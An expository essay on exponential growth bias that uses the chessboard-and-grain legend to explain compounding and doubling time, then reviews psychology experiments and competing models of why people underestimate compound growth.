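# Why people misjudge exponential growth, and whether a right answer shows reasoning or memory

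## Doubling, compounding and three ways to reach an answer

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in every equal period. Savings at a fixed rate of interest grow this way, as do bacteria while their food lasts and infections early in an epidemic. People who judge such growth without calculating usually guess far too low, a tendency researchers call exponential growth bias. Correct answers are also hard to interpret, because a person may have worked out the figure or only heard it before. The standard example of doubling, the grains on the chessboard, shows both problems.

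### The grains on the chessboard

In the legend, an Indian sage, whom many versions call Sissa, invents chess and asks his king for one grain on the first square of the board, two on the second, four on the third, and so on up to the sixty-fourth. The earliest known writer to tell the story is the biographer Ibn Khallikan, whose version MacTutor's *Mathematical games and recreations* dates to 1256. The calculation is older. According to Encyclopaedia Iranica's *Chess*, the scholar al-Biruni treated it in his *Chronology*, which Encyclopaedia Iranica's *Āṯār al-Bāqīa* dates to AD 1000. The story may also go back further, since a modern retelling, *The Invention of Chess* (2018), draws mostly on the ninth-century historian al-Ya'qubi. But that retelling also borrows from Carl Sagan, so the doubled grains may not come from al-Ya'qubi.

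The arithmetic is just doubling. The eighth square, at the end of the first row, holds 128 grains, the sixteenth holds 32,768, and the twenty-first is the first to hold more than a million. Square n holds 2^(n − 1) grains. The exponent is one less than the square's number because the first grain is there before any doubling starts. The last square, the sixty-fourth, therefore holds 2^63 grains, or 9,223,372,036,854,775,808.

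Every square after the first holds one grain more than all the earlier squares together. The second square has 2 grains against 1, the third has 4 against 3, and the fourth has 8 against 7. This pattern continues for the whole board because each square holds twice as many grains as the one before. If the squares so far hold T grains and the next holds T + 1, the new total is 2T + 1. The square after that holds twice T + 1, which is 2T + 2, again one more than the total. The last square holds 2^63 grains, so the squares before it hold 2^63 − 1, and the whole board holds 2^64 − 1, or 18,446,744,073,709,551,615.

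At about 65 milligrams a grain, that much wheat weighs some 1.2 trillion tonnes, roughly 1,400 times the 2025/26 world harvest. Very little of it lies on the early squares. In *The Invention of Chess*, the ruler is a queen who thinks the reward too small and starts to measure it out. When she sends for the court mathematician after the sixteenth square, a quarter of the way through the board, she has measured out a little over four kilograms. The first thirty-two squares together hold about 279 tonnes, and the thirty-third alone holds one grain more than all of them combined.

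### Growth that multiplies and growth that adds

The general formula for exponential growth is

amount = start × (1 + rate)^periods

where the rate is the growth per period, as a fraction of the amount at the beginning of that period. For the last square of the chessboard the start is 1, the rate is 1 (that is, 100 per cent) and the number of periods is 63. For a deposit of 100 at 10 per cent a year, the start is 100 and the rate is 0.10, so each year multiplies the balance by 1.10.

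Linear growth adds the same amount in every period instead. A jar into which someone puts 10 a year, starting from 100, grows linearly. The jar and the deposit begin alike:

| After | Adding 10 a year | Growing 10 per cent a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 110 | 110 |
| 2 years | 120 | 121 |
| 10 years | 200 | 259 |
| 30 years | 400 | 1,745 |
| 50 years | 600 | 11,739 |

After two years, the columns differ by one unit, which is the interest on the first year's interest. This is compounding, or growth on past growth as well as on the starting amount. The rest of the right-hand column also comes from compounding.

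Someone who knows only that the balance went from 100 to 110 cannot tell which column it belongs to. Linear extrapolation, continuing a series by adding the same amount each period, fits those two figures exactly. If the balance is compounding, the extrapolation is 23 per cent too low after ten years and 77 per cent too low after thirty. The error grows over time even though the person makes the same mistake every year.

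Exponential growth means growth by a constant factor over equal periods, though in everyday speech "exponential" often misleadingly just means fast. A quantity that starts at 100 and grows by 1 per cent a year is growing exponentially, yet it stays below the amount in the jar in the left-hand column for more than 360 years. The size of the result depends on the rate and on how long the growth lasts.

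### Doubling time

Because a constant factor is hard to picture, people often restate a growth rate as a doubling time, the time an exponentially growing quantity takes to double. To find it, set the formula equal to twice the start:

start × (1 + rate)^T = 2 × start

The start cancels, so the doubling time is the same for a small amount as for a large one. Taking logarithms of what remains gives

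T = ln 2 / ln(1 + rate)

where ln is the natural logarithm and ln 2 is about 0.693. At 8 per cent a year, ln 1.08 is about 0.077, and T comes to 9.01 years.

The rule of 72 estimates the same figure by dividing 72 by the rate in per cent, which here gives 72 / 8 = 9 years. It works because ln(1 + rate) is close to the rate itself when the rate is small, so the doubling time is roughly 69.3 divided by the percentage. But the logarithm is always below the rate, so a somewhat larger numerator is more accurate at ordinary interest rates, and 72 also divides evenly by 2, 3, 4, 6, 8, 9 and 12. The rule is inaccurate for fast growth. On the chessboard, where the rate is 100 per cent, it gives a doubling time of 0.72 of a square instead of one.

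Doubling times make compound growth easier to calculate. Money earning 8 per cent a year doubles about every nine years, so over 45 years it doubles about five times and grows by a factor of about 32 (2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2). Compounding year by year gives 31.9. Someone who forgets the interest on interest, and counts only 8 per cent of the original deposit each year, gets a factor of 4.6.

### Intuition, reasoning and retrieval

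In ordinary language, the king's feeling that Sissa has asked for very little is an intuition. In *On the study of statistical intuitions* (1982), the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky separated three senses of "intuitive". First, a judgment is intuitive if someone reaches it by informal reasoning, without analytic methods or deliberate calculation. Their example is a research psychologist who picks a sample size by feel and then tests the results with formal statistics. Second, a fact or a formal rule is intuitive if it fits the layman's picture of the world. It seems obvious that each ticket has a smaller chance in a lottery with more tickets, but few people readily believe that a group of 23 people is more likely than not to include a shared birthday. Third, a rule is part of a person's intuitions if the person follows it in normal conduct, as native speakers follow the grammar of their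 language.

All three senses of "intuitive" apply to the chessboard, but to different parts of the problem. The king's low estimate is an intuitive judgment, and the true total is highly counter-intuitive. Yet most adults can easily double a small number, so the procedure that generates the total is itself among their intuitions. Kahneman and Tversky noted that a chain of highly intuitive steps can lead to a highly unexpected conclusion, as it did for the pupils of Socrates, and asked whether such a conclusion should count as intuitive. They cited a test by the psychologist Martin Braine, under which a statement is intuitive only if its truth is immediately compelling and it can be defended in a single step. By that standard, the total is not intuitive even though each doubling is. An interviewer who leads somebody from square to square until the size of the sum becomes plain is therefore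 teaching the person as well as testing them.

Kahneman and Tversky's account of intuitive judgment also makes intuition an informal kind of reasoning, so it would be a mistake to treat the two as opposites and ask which of them produced each answer. Later usage puts more emphasis on speed. *Intuition in Kahneman and Tversky's psychology of rationality*, a 2014 book chapter, says that the idea that intuitions are fast, automatic and produced by mental rules of thumb is peculiar to the twentieth century, and that both critics and followers of the two psychologists have held it. A workable definition, drawing on both accounts, is that an intuition is a judgment someone reaches quickly, without deliberate calculation or explicit steps.

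Reasoning means working out an answer from the facts of the problem, in one or more steps. Retrieval means recalling an answer, a rule or a procedure from memory. Both terms describe where an answer comes from, while intuition describes how quickly and explicitly it comes, so a quick answer can come from either reasoning or retrieval. Most people who are asked what follows 1, 2, 4, 8 immediately say 16. Some double the 8, while others recite the next power of two from memory, and they may not always be able to say which they did.

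### Three routes to the same total

Suppose someone is asked how many grains the full chessboard holds and correctly answers 2^64 − 1. They could have reached that answer in at least three ways.

The person may have recalled the total. Anyone who has read the story with its ending can do this without thinking about boards or grains, but they will also repeat any error in their source. *The Invention of Chess* puts the weight of the wheat at 75 billion tons, which would make each grain weigh about 4 milligrams, some sixteen times too little. A reader who multiplied the number of grains by a plausible weight per grain would catch this error.

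Or the person may have remembered a formula. The grains form a geometric progression, a series in which each term is a fixed multiple of the one before, and school algebra has a formula for its sum. Halai, in *The Indian Story Used to Explain rO*, derives it for this very problem. Call the first term a, the common ratio r, the number of terms n and the sum S:

S = a + ar + ar^2 + … + ar^(n − 1)

Multiplying every term by r gives

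rS = ar + ar^2 + … + ar^(n − 1) + ar^n

Subtract the first line from the second and everything cancels except ar^n and a, which leaves S(r − 1) = a(r^n − 1), or

S = a(r^n − 1) / (r − 1)

With a = 1, r = 2 and n = 64, the sum is 2^64 − 1. A person can use the formula correctly after forgetting the subtraction that justifies it, or without ever having seen that subtraction.

People who know a formula must also recognise when a problem calls for it. Kahneman and Tversky describe a case where people failed to do this. One of them asked squash players who knew some statistics whether the better player should prefer a game to 9 points or a game to 15. Most said it made no difference. When they were told that a freak result is less likely in a large sample than in a small one, nearly all of them immediately agreed that the longer game favours the better player. They already knew the rule but had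 not recognised a squash game as a sample. Kahneman and Tversky call this an error of application, as opposed to an error of comprehension, in which people do not accept the rule. Someone who guesses too low on the chessboard problem could be making either error.

The remaining way is to extend a pattern from the first few squares. The running totals are 1, 3, 7, 15 and 31, each one less than a power of two. The total after n squares appears to be 2^n − 1, which gives 2^64 − 1 for the whole board. But a pattern in five numbers is only a conjecture. When points on a circle are joined by straight lines, for example, the greatest number of regions inside is 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 for one to five points, but 31 for six. The chessboard pattern does continue, because each new square turns a total of T into 2T + 1, and a careful solver would want that argument before trusting the sixty-fourth case.

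A solver who needs only the approximate size of the number can use a shortcut. Ten doublings multiply a quantity by 1,024, or about a thousand. Sixty doublings therefore multiply it by about a thousand six times over, or 10^18, and four more multiply that by 16. The resulting estimate of 16 quintillion is 13 per cent too low, but probably far closer than most people's unaided guesses.

Plain recall uses only memory, while the other two routes combine memory with reasoning. A solver who uses the formula has to reason a little to get the starting value, the ratio and the number of terms from the board. Working from the first squares also takes memory, because it relies on sums the solver learned by heart as a child. The routes differ in how much of the answer the solver must already remember, but they all give the same figure, 2^64 − 1.

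The form of an answer sometimes hints at how someone reached it. Somebody who recites all twenty digits without pen or calculator has most likely memorised them, while "about 16 quintillion" sounds like an estimate. Written working can also mislead, though it seems like better evidence. Halai works through a problem from the *Lilavati*, a twelfth-century Indian textbook, in which a man gives away 2 cowrie shells on the first day and doubles his gift daily for thirty days. The total, 2,147,483,646 cowries, is correct, but the line of working before it is missing a digit from 2^30 and, as written, would give a total about ten times smaller. This is presumably a typing error, but it means the printed steps did not produce the answer, which a reader who looked only at the final figure would miss.

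The chessboard problem is also famous, so an adult who answers it correctly may well have met it before. Singmaster's (1996) chronology of recreational mathematics lists geometric progressions on tablets from Nippur, in Mesopotamia, from around 2300 BC, and George Gamow and Carl Sagan both told the chessboard story in popular books. Adults may well have also met a newer puzzle about lily pads that double daily, which psychologists have used a great deal.

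Changing the numbers in a problem can show that a right answer wasn't simply remembered, but not whether the person remembered the formula or worked it out. If the grains triple from square to square instead of doubling, the famous total is useless, and someone who knows only that total will be stuck. A person who knows the formula puts in r = 3 and gets (3^64 − 1) / 2. A person who works from the first squares finds running totals of 1, 4, 13 and 40, sees that each is one less than a power of three, divided by two, and writes down the same expression.

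## Experiments in which people continue a growing series

Anyone who hears the chessboard story knows the rule and can, with patience, work out the total. In practice, people more often see a few past figures and have to estimate later ones. Wagenaar and Sagaria tested that kind of judgment in *Misperception of exponential growth* (1975), and psychologists debated how to interpret the answers for much of the next decade.

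### The pollution index

In the best-known problem from the experiment, an index of pollution takes these values in five successive years:

3, 7, 20, 55, 148

Wagenaar and Sagaria asked their subjects to estimate, by intuition, where the index would stand five years after the last figure. The figures are powers of the constant e, about 2.718, rounded to whole numbers, so each is roughly 2.7 times the one before. The last figure was the fifth power, 148, and the correct answer was the tenth, 22,026. Ninety per cent of the subjects gave an estimate less than half that size.

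Linear extrapolation gives far less than half the correct figure. The index rose by 93 in the last year, from 55 to 148, and adding 93 a year for five more years gives 613, about one thirty-sixth of the correct figure. Linear extrapolation falls behind almost at once, giving 241 instead of 403 after one year and 334 instead of 1,097 after two.

It is easy to read too much into the ninety per cent, however, because errors in a growth factor also compound. A subject who multiplied by 2.37 each year instead of 2.72, a factor only 13 per cent too low, would reach about 11,013, half the target. Rounding in the printed figures can also lower an answer. Someone who took the growth factor from the first two, 7 divided by 3, and applied it correctly for five years would reach about 10,200 and count among the ninety per cent. To find out how much of the growth people had taken in, Wagenaar and Sagaria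 had to compare answers to series that grew at different speeds.

### How much of the growth people took in

Timmers and Wagenaar, in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, a follow-up from 1977, restate the formula that came out of this comparison. Suppose a series follows

y = e^(bx)

where x counts the years and the exponent b sets the speed of growth. The series then multiplies by e^b every year. The subjects' estimates behaved as if the yearly multiplier were

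α × e^(βb)

Here β (beta) is the fraction of the true exponent that a person takes into account, and α (alpha) is an extra multiplier that stays the same however fast the series grows. For a perfect forecaster, both are 1. Somebody who multiplies every series by 1.5 a year has a β of 0 and an α of 1.5. So β measures sensitivity to growth, and α measures a general willingness to name large numbers.

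For most subjects, β was about 0.20 when the series came as numbers and about 0.04 when it came as a graph. In the pollution problem b is 1, so if α is 1, a person with a β of 0.20 expects the index to grow by 22 per cent a year, when it actually grows by 172 per cent. That person's estimate rises from 148 to 403 in five years, a level the real index reaches in one. With a β of 0.04, the estimate reaches only 181 after five years.

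In practice α was 1.0 or slightly more. A value above 1 helps a little, since an α of 1.1 lifts the five-year estimate from 403 to about 650. Better and worse forecasters also differed in α, while β hardly differed between people. The people who came closer to the target had mostly chosen bigger numbers in general, and they were no better at telling a fast series from a slow one. Timmers and Wagenaar suggest that the task was too hard to bring out differences in sensitivity. The figures on the page run from 3 to 148, and the correct answer is about 150 times the last figure.

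In another version of the task, subjects forecast each year in turn instead of going straight to the last one. They did no better, but they applied the same multiplier at every step. Wagenaar and Timmers later called this the most direct evidence that people use the correct rule with the wrong parameters. The constant multiplier does count against plain linear extrapolation, because a person who was adding would have shown a falling multiplier. Adding 93 a year to 148 multiplies the index by 1.63 in the first year, 1.39 in the second and 1.18 in the fifth.

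### Turning the series upside down

Timmers and Wagenaar wanted a way of presenting growth that an ordinary person could follow, and they tried inverting the statistic. Population growth can appear as square miles per inhabitant, and rising prices as the litres of petrol that a dollar buys. Both figures shrink as the underlying quantity grows. Their illustration for the years 1971 to 1975 is

22,026, 8,103, 2,981, 1,097, 403

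and the best prediction for 1980 is 3. Many readers, they remark, will believe this more easily than they believe the climb from 148 to 22,026, though the two series contain the same proportional change.

In the experiment, 35 students at Utrecht received 21 falling series, which started near 1,000, 25,000 or 625,000 and fell by between about 10 and 67 per cent a year. The students had thirty seconds for each series and were told to estimate, not to apply formal mathematics. One group predicted the value for 1980.

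Estimates improved a great deal. The median student's estimates reflected between 54 and 65 per cent of the exponent, depending on the starting size, and about a quarter of the students met the mathematical norm. Students at the third quartile, with three in four doing better, stayed close to the old level, with a β between 0.22 and 0.31. In the illustration above, the values fitted to series of similar size give an estimate of about 3 at the first quartile, 10 at the median and 75 at the third. The median estimate is still nearly four times too high, but a β of 0.20 on the rising series makes estimates wrong by a factor of more than thirty, even with an α of 1.1.

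Timmers and Wagenaar took quartiles separately for each series, so the quarter who met the norm were not entirely the same students each time, though students tended to keep their rank from one series to the next. They could not have scored well by answering "almost nothing" every time, because a series that starts at 1,000 and loses 10 per cent a year is still at about 400 in 1980.

Timmers and Wagenaar suggest that a falling series brings people into the right range before they start, because its first five figures cover nearly the whole distance to the answer and zero limits how far anyone can go wrong. They compare this with Tversky and Kahneman's 1973 finding that people estimate 8 × 7 × 6 and so on down to 1 much better than the same product written from 1 upwards, because the first few steps already give a large number. On this account, part of the improvement comes from having less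 room for error. But β rose as well, so the students were also responding more to differences in speed. Individual differences, which had appeared in α on the rising series, now appeared in β. Timmers and Wagenaar compare this to testing strength with a weight of a hundred kilograms, which might separate strong people from weak ones when a weight of a thousand could not.

A second group saw the same 21 series and named the year in which each would reach a certain level. The right answer was always 1980. Even the students at the third quartile said 1980 or 1982. These answers look very accurate, but errors seem small when they are measured in years. If a quantity halves every year, someone whose forecast is two years late overestimates the amount by a factor of four.

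Timmers and Wagenaar then turned to graphs. Near the bottom of a graph, nobody can see whether a falling curve is heading for 3 or for 148, so they drew one rising and one falling curve on each sheet and asked 27 students which would reach the edge of the graph first. The two curves always reached it together. Half the sheets were mirror images, so that a preference for "up" or "down" could not produce the result. In 67 per cent of 1,944 judgments the students chose the curve with the negative exponent, which does most of its bending early, in the part they could see. The preference was strong for the fastest curves and absent for the slowest. Timmers and Wagenaar estimate that β for such curves was at least 0.37, a smaller gain than with numbers. They also concede that linear extrapolation would produce the same choices, because a straight line continues a curve well once most of its bending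 is over.

### A rival account: people fit a simpler curve

All this assumes that people multiply, and merely multiply by too little. Jones (1984), in *Perception of inflation*, argues that they do something else, a view the psychologist had been developing since 1977. In Jones's account people continue a series with the simplest suitable polynomial, a formula built from whole-number powers of x. For a series that speeds up, this is the quadratic, whose highest power is x². A quadratic's yearly increases are not constant, as they are on a straight line, but they grow by a constant amount. The pollution index shows how much turns on the choice of rule:

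| Way of continuing 3, 7, 20, 55, 148 | One year on | Five years on |
|---|---|---|
| Adding 93 every year | 241 | 613 |
| Best-fitting quadratic | 248 | 955 |
| Fourth-power polynomial through all five figures | 358 | 4,353 |
| Multiplying by e every year | 403 | 22,026 |

Jones reports that estimates over a range of series fell fairly closely below the best-fitting quadratic, which is a good fit for a simple idea. But the two-parameter formula, with α between 1.0 and 1.1, gives a five-year estimate between about 400 and 650. This range also includes the linear answer of 613, so one problem of this kind cannot distinguish between the accounts.

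Timmers and Wagenaar thought that falling series could. On the series that ends 1,097, 403, a straight line through the last two figures drops below zero in the following year. Someone who extrapolated linearly would therefore expect too steep a fall, but the students had expected too shallow a fall. Timmers and Wagenaar extended this objection to polynomials in general. The best-fitting quadratic fails differently, because it soon turns upwards and would put the index at about 71,000 in 1980. No one who expected the decline to continue would give that answer.

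So the reply counts against the straight line and the quadratic. It is weaker against the looser claim that people choose whichever polynomial suits the series, since Jones proposed the quadratic for series that accelerate and could propose another form for series that level off. But Keren (1984), in *Do not inflate exponentially the evidence for the polynomial model*, objects that no experiment supported the scheme Jones had published for matching the type of polynomial to the steepness of the series. Keren also finds the numbers in Jones's formula hard to interpret psychologically, whereas β and α at least correspond to something a person might do: underestimate the exponent, notice that the growth is more than linear, and compensate by aiming higher.

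Timmers and Wagenaar preferred a compromise. They suggested that people may look at the differences between neighbouring figures, as Jones supposed, but use them to form an impression of the growth factor. The larger the differences, the faster the growth would seem.

### More observations, lower estimates

If people judge growth from the gaps between figures, as this compromise assumes, showing them more figures over the same stretch should make their estimates worse, because the gaps shrink. The early polynomial account implied the opposite, since a curve that has to pass through more points needs higher powers of x, which climb faster. Wagenaar and Timmers tested the two predictions against each other in their 1978 paper, *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points*.

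They gave 128 psychology students at Leiden series of three, five or seven figures that ran between the same two end points. There were four growth rates, and the students had twenty seconds per problem. Each student also worked through twelve filler problems in which every figure had a constant of about 100, 200 or 300 added to it. For the series from 3 to 148, the polynomial predictions and the typical answers, calculated here from the lines that Wagenaar and Timmers fitted to the data, come out as follows:

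| Figures shown | Polynomial through every figure | Best-fitting quadratic | Typical answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 20, 148 | 737 | 737 | about 780 |
| 3, 7, 20, 55, 148 | 2,625 | 735 | about 440 |
| 3, 5, 10, 20, 39, 76, 148 | 4,035 | 722 | about 320 |

Exponential growth would give about 8,100. All the answers are far too low, and they fall as people see more figures. The polynomial through every figure predicts the answers well with three figures, but with more figures its forecasts move in the opposite direction from the answers. Jones's later version, which uses a best-fitting quadratic, avoids this problem, but its forecast is nearly the same in every row, so it doesn't explain why the answers fall.

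Seeing fewer figures did not make the students more sensitive to growth. In all three conditions β was close to zero (−0.09, 0.07 and 0.03), which means that the students multiplied the last figure by a roughly fixed amount, however fast the series grew. This amount was about 7.6 with three figures, 2.2 with five and 1.9 with seven. Wagenaar and Timmers describe the effect of a sparse series as a general feeling that the answer would be large. Students who saw fewer figures happened to be nearer the target because the target was also large.

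The wording of the problem was ambiguous. It gave observations from "the last k years" and asked for the value after "another k years", where k was 3, 5 or 7. Wagenaar and Timmers treated the figures as spanning the whole period, so that the next period repeats the same stretch of growth and the target is 8,100. A student could as easily have read them as one figure per year. The target would then be about 60,000 with three figures and three years, 22,026 with five and five, and about 16,000 with seven and seven. A student who read the question this way and made no mistakes would also have answered higher when shown fewer figures.

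But this misunderstanding, if it happened, cannot explain the result. It would have widened the gap between the groups on the faster series, but the fitted lines are slightly closer together there. When the students saw five figures, the number of years mentioned in the problem also made no significant difference to their answers.

More observations also went with worse forecasts when people saw growth without numbers. *The pond-and-duckweed problem* (Wagenaar and Timmers, 1979) reported this result from three experiments on duckweed spreading over a pond. The effect is therefore less likely to come from how students handle printed figures, such as rounding them or looking for a pattern in the digits. The result also runs against the natural advice to check on a growing problem more often, because each check would then show a smaller and less alarming change.

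### Series with no stated rule

Jones's more basic objection to these experiments was that no single continuation is correct unless the subjects are told what kind of process produced the figures. The same doubt applies to the pollution index as to the count of regions in a circle, which looks like doubling only at first. The fourth-power polynomial in the first table above passes exactly through 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148, while the powers of e match those figures only after rounding. The polynomial gives an answer of 4,353, so a subject who gave that answer would have made no mathematical mistake.

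The objection has limits, because few people would think of a fourth-power polynomial for pollution and the problems gave some guidance about the process. The students in 1977 had to suppose that nothing would stop the trend, and those in 1978 that it would go on "uninhibited". But an uninhibited process can grow in more than one way, and some people may have had reasons to expect this one to slow down. A low answer to the pollution problem could reflect a different assumption about the world as easily as a failure to grasp compounding.

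Hamann (2022), in *On getting it right by being wrong*, calls the 1975 experiment "seriously flawed" and observes that researchers still cite it, even increasingly. Hamann also takes it as a reminder of how readily experienced researchers underestimate exponential dynamics, and urges them to check the study before citing it. The ninety per cent figure and the particular values of β come from the original problems and share their weaknesses. The broader finding, that unaided forecasts of compound growth are much too low, needs support from experiments that state the growth rule explicitly.

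Keren had run such experiments by 1983 to compare people with different experience of inflation. In one condition, Canadian subjects were told that an object had cost $0.61, $1.04, $1.76 and $3.00 in four successive years, and that inflation had been 70 per cent a year over this period. They then estimated its cost after another 13 years at the same rate. The question has one right answer, $2,971.40, which is $3.00 multiplied by 1.70 thirteen times. The median estimate was $20.70.

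Jones's complaint about the missing rule does not apply to this result, and the error is enormous. Jones accepted both points but disputed the cause of the error. Fitting the two-parameter formula to the median answer means assuming that people started from $5.73 instead of $3.00 and let that amount grow for 2.43 years instead of 13. Jones found this implausible because the subjects had the correct values in front of them. The best-fitting quadratic gives $55.40, which is much closer to what people said.

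But linear extrapolation comes even closer to the median answer. The price rose by $1.24 in the last year, and thirteen more rises of that size would bring it to $19.12. Someone who added 70 per cent of $3.00, or $2.10, every year instead of compounding would get $30.30. The median lies between these two figures, so on this problem at least, the subjects' answers were about what simple addition would produce, even though they had been told the percentage.

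Keren later tested Israelis, who had recently lived through high inflation. Their estimates were higher than the Canadians', though still too low, and both sides agreed that experience was the likely reason. Jones added that the Israelis' estimates lay above the quadratic while the Canadians' had lain below it, as a theory of learning from experience would predict. Keren replied that this difference depended on the choice of reference level, and that the exponential formula gives the same pattern if that level is slightly lower. Participants were not assigned to experience high or low inflation, so other differences between the two groups may have contributed.

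It is also unclear whether the Israelis had come to understand compounding better or only remembered that prices can rise to startling levels. Keren's fitted values favour the first explanation, since β was higher in the Israeli groups. In the 1975 experiment, by contrast, experience had mostly raised α, the general readiness to give large answers.

The questions in Schonger and Sele's *Intuition and exponential growth* (2021) also state the rule, as either a growth rate or a doubling time. A researcher can therefore count an answer as an error without guessing which kind of growth the subject had in mind.

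### From the answer back to the method

An explicit rule determines the right answer, but it does not show how a person reached a wrong one. Suppose two people predict that the pollution index will reach 613. One added 93 five times, while the other badly misjudged the growth factor and multiplied by 1.33 five times. Wagenaar and Sagaria's formula can describe both answers equally well, and a researcher who sees only the final figure cannot tell which method each person used.

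Schonger and Sele distinguish "as-if" models, which only try to predict what people believe or do, from accounts of the thinking itself. The two-parameter formula predicts well, accounting for at least 93 per cent of the variation in the quartile estimates for the falling series. But students who had thirty seconds to answer are unlikely to have been raising e to a fifth of the correct power. Keren, who defended the formula, conceded that the existing data could not strictly test it against Jones's polynomials, and called for different experiments.

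Step-by-step forecasts are more informative, because the first person's multipliers would fall from year to year while the second person's would stay at 1.33. But asking for a figure for every year may change how people forecast. Each answer gives them a new starting point, so they may begin to multiply when they would otherwise have estimated the final value in one step.

It is no easier to tell how people reached good answers. The students who met the norm on falling series might have had an accurate feeling for the rate. Or they might have ignored their instructions and noticed that each figure was a little over a third of the one before. Thirty seconds is enough for a quick student to roughly divide 403 by 1,097 and apply that ratio a few times. They could also have remembered from school that such a series flattens out near zero. The instruction to estimate discourages calculation, and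 the time limit makes it harder, but neither rules it out.

Ebersbach and colleagues tested growth judgments in children who had not yet been taught exponents. If such a child expects a doubling quantity to pull further and further ahead of one that grows by equal steps, the child cannot be recalling a formula from an algebra lesson. The expectation may still come from another kind of memory, since children double numbers in games and hear stories like the one about grain doubling on each square of a chessboard. A low estimate is harder to interpret in a child than in an adult, because a child may understand that the quantity grows faster and faster but not yet have a firm grasp of the large numbers needed to express it.

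## What people may be calculating, and when a low forecast is sensible

Economists can use a formula for people's beliefs about compound interest to predict how much they will save or borrow, even if people don't actually calculate that way. Explaining why someone's estimate is low requires more than the formula, because a faulty calculation, a misread curve and a reasonable expectation that growth will slow can all produce the same number.

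### Part compound, part simple

Levy and Tasoff, in *Exponential-Growth Bias and Lifecycle Consumption*, proposed a formula for the economist's purpose. They assume that after T periods of growth at rate i, a person believes that each unit of money has become

(1 + a × i)^T + (1 − a) × i × T

where a measures the person's accuracy. If a is 1, the second part vanishes and the person is right. If a is 0, the money grows in a straight line, as it does with simple interest. In between, it is as if some of the interest went into an account that compounds at the lower rate a × i, while the rest went under a mattress and earned nothing. Levy and Tasoff add that this picture is "not meant to be taken literally".

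If a is 0.5 and interest is 10 per cent a year, a person expects 100 to become 110 after one year and 120.25 after two, when the true two-year figure is 121. The first-year figure is correct for every value of a, because nothing has compounded yet. But under the exponent formula from the series experiments, someone who takes in only a fraction β of the exponent, and makes no other adjustment, already gives too low a figure after one year. Levy and Tasoff count this against the formula, since three quarters of the people they surveyed got such one-period questions exactly right.

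The two formulas also predict different errors for things that shrink. An asset of 100 that loses 10 per cent a year is worth 59 after five years. Someone who subtracts 10 every year gets 50, which is too low, while someone who uses only half the exponent gets 77, which is too high. Levy and Tasoff report that their data support the low answer. But Timmers and Wagenaar's students, who saw falling figures and no stated rate, mostly guessed too high. People may handle a percentage differently from a row of numbers.

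### Two growth rates and no single weight

Schonger and Sele write the mixture more simply, as an average of the exponential answer, with weight a, and the linear answer, with weight 1 − a. This differs slightly from Levy and Tasoff's formula because the exponential part grows at the full rate. Medians from Schonger and Sele's experiment with Swiss university students can be used to test both versions and the exponent formula.

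The students read that a country had 974 infected people and that the number grew by 26 per cent a day. At that rate, the number would reach 999,253 after 30 days. Adding 26 per cent of the original 974 every day gives about 8,570, and the median answer was 15,000. At 9 per cent a day, the correct figure is 12,923, linear growth gives about 3,600, and the median answer was 5,000.

For the weighted average, a is the fraction of the distance from the linear answer to the correct one that the median covers:

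at 26 per cent, a = (15,000 − 8,571) / (999,253 − 8,571), or about 0.006

at 9 per cent, a = (5,000 − 3,604) / (12,923 − 3,604), or about 0.15

For the exponent formula, with α fixed at 1, β is the logarithm of the growth factor people expected divided by the logarithm of the true growth factor. This gives ln(15,000 / 974) / ln(999,253 / 974), or 0.39, at the higher rate and 0.63 at the lower. The last column of the table shows the median predicted for the higher-rate question from the value that fits the 9 per cent question. The actual median was 15,000.

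| Formula | Value at 26 per cent | Value at 9 per cent | Median predicted at 26 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted average (a) | 0.006 | 0.15 | 157,000 |
| Exponent formula (β, with α = 1) | 0.39 | 0.63 | 78,000 |
| Levy and Tasoff's own formula (a) | 0.31 | 0.51 | 43,000 |

None of them keeps the same value at both rates. Levy and Tasoff's own version comes closest, but it still overshoots almost threefold. Letting α vary as well gives a perfect fit, with β at 0.25 and α at 2.7, but two free parameters will nearly always fit two medians. These values would also mean that people expect 974 cases to become about 2,760 in one day. The mixture fits the Canadians' answers to Keren's inflation question even less well. Their median was below the simple-interest answer, so no value of a between 0 and 1 can reproduce it.

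All these values describe the median answer in a group. The student who gives the median answer at 26 per cent may not be the one who gives it at 9 per cent. A group in which some people add, some compound and some guess also has a median, even though its members share no rule.

Compounding correctly for three days and then adding the same number of cases each day for the remaining 27 fits the two medians better than any of the formulas. At 26 per cent, the count reaches 1,948 after three days, and 27 further rises of 507 bring it to about 15,600. At 9 per cent, the same procedure gives about 4,300. Once the three days are fixed, the procedure has nothing left to adjust, and it fits both medians about as well as could be expected, but two medians are far too little evidence that anybody uses it. Longer forecasts would help to separate the possibilities. With each formula set to match the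 median at 26 per cent, the weighted average predicts 6.7 million cases after 60 days and Levy and Tasoff's own formula predicts about 108,000. The three-day procedure gives 31,000.

### Noisy curves that look quadratic

Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022), in *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, looked for the error in perception instead of arithmetic. They had 521 people extend the trend in a scatterplot. They varied the shape of the trend (a straight line or an exponential curve), the amount of noise (random scatter around the trend), the way people answered (by pointing or by giving a number), and the scale of the vertical axis (linear or logarithmic). On a logarithmic axis, equal distances stand for equal multiplications, so exponential growth appears as a straight line.

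People extended straight lines precisely and with almost no bias, but they consistently underestimated noisy exponentials, whether they answered by pointing or by giving numbers. When the exponential had no noise, they perceived its growth properly, according to Dehaene's (2025) lecture slides on this research, *La perception des tendances et des courbes*. People who knew more mathematics made smaller errors on the noisy curves. A logarithmic axis also reduced the error, although a later study, *Is my visualization better than yours?*, found that people overestimated growth on a logarithmic axis and underestimated it on a linear one.

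To explain the pattern, Ciccione and colleagues used an ideal-observer model, which infers the most likely curve behind the dots, and added a bias so that it sometimes classifies a noisy exponential as a quadratic. The idea builds on a 2021 experiment, also described by Dehaene, in which people extended straight lines, bent lines, quadratics and waves that all had the same slope at the right-hand edge. Their answers depended on the type of curve, so they were not just extending the last visible stretch. A model that selected the most likely function from a short list, with a penalty for complexity, reproduced much of their behavior.

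An exponential is easy to mistake for a quadratic over a short range. Between x = 0 and x = 2, the curve e^x rises from 1 to 7.4, and a well-chosen quadratic stays within about 0.12 of it. A little scatter in the data hides a gap of that size. But at x = 5, the exponential is 148 and the same quadratic is only 39.

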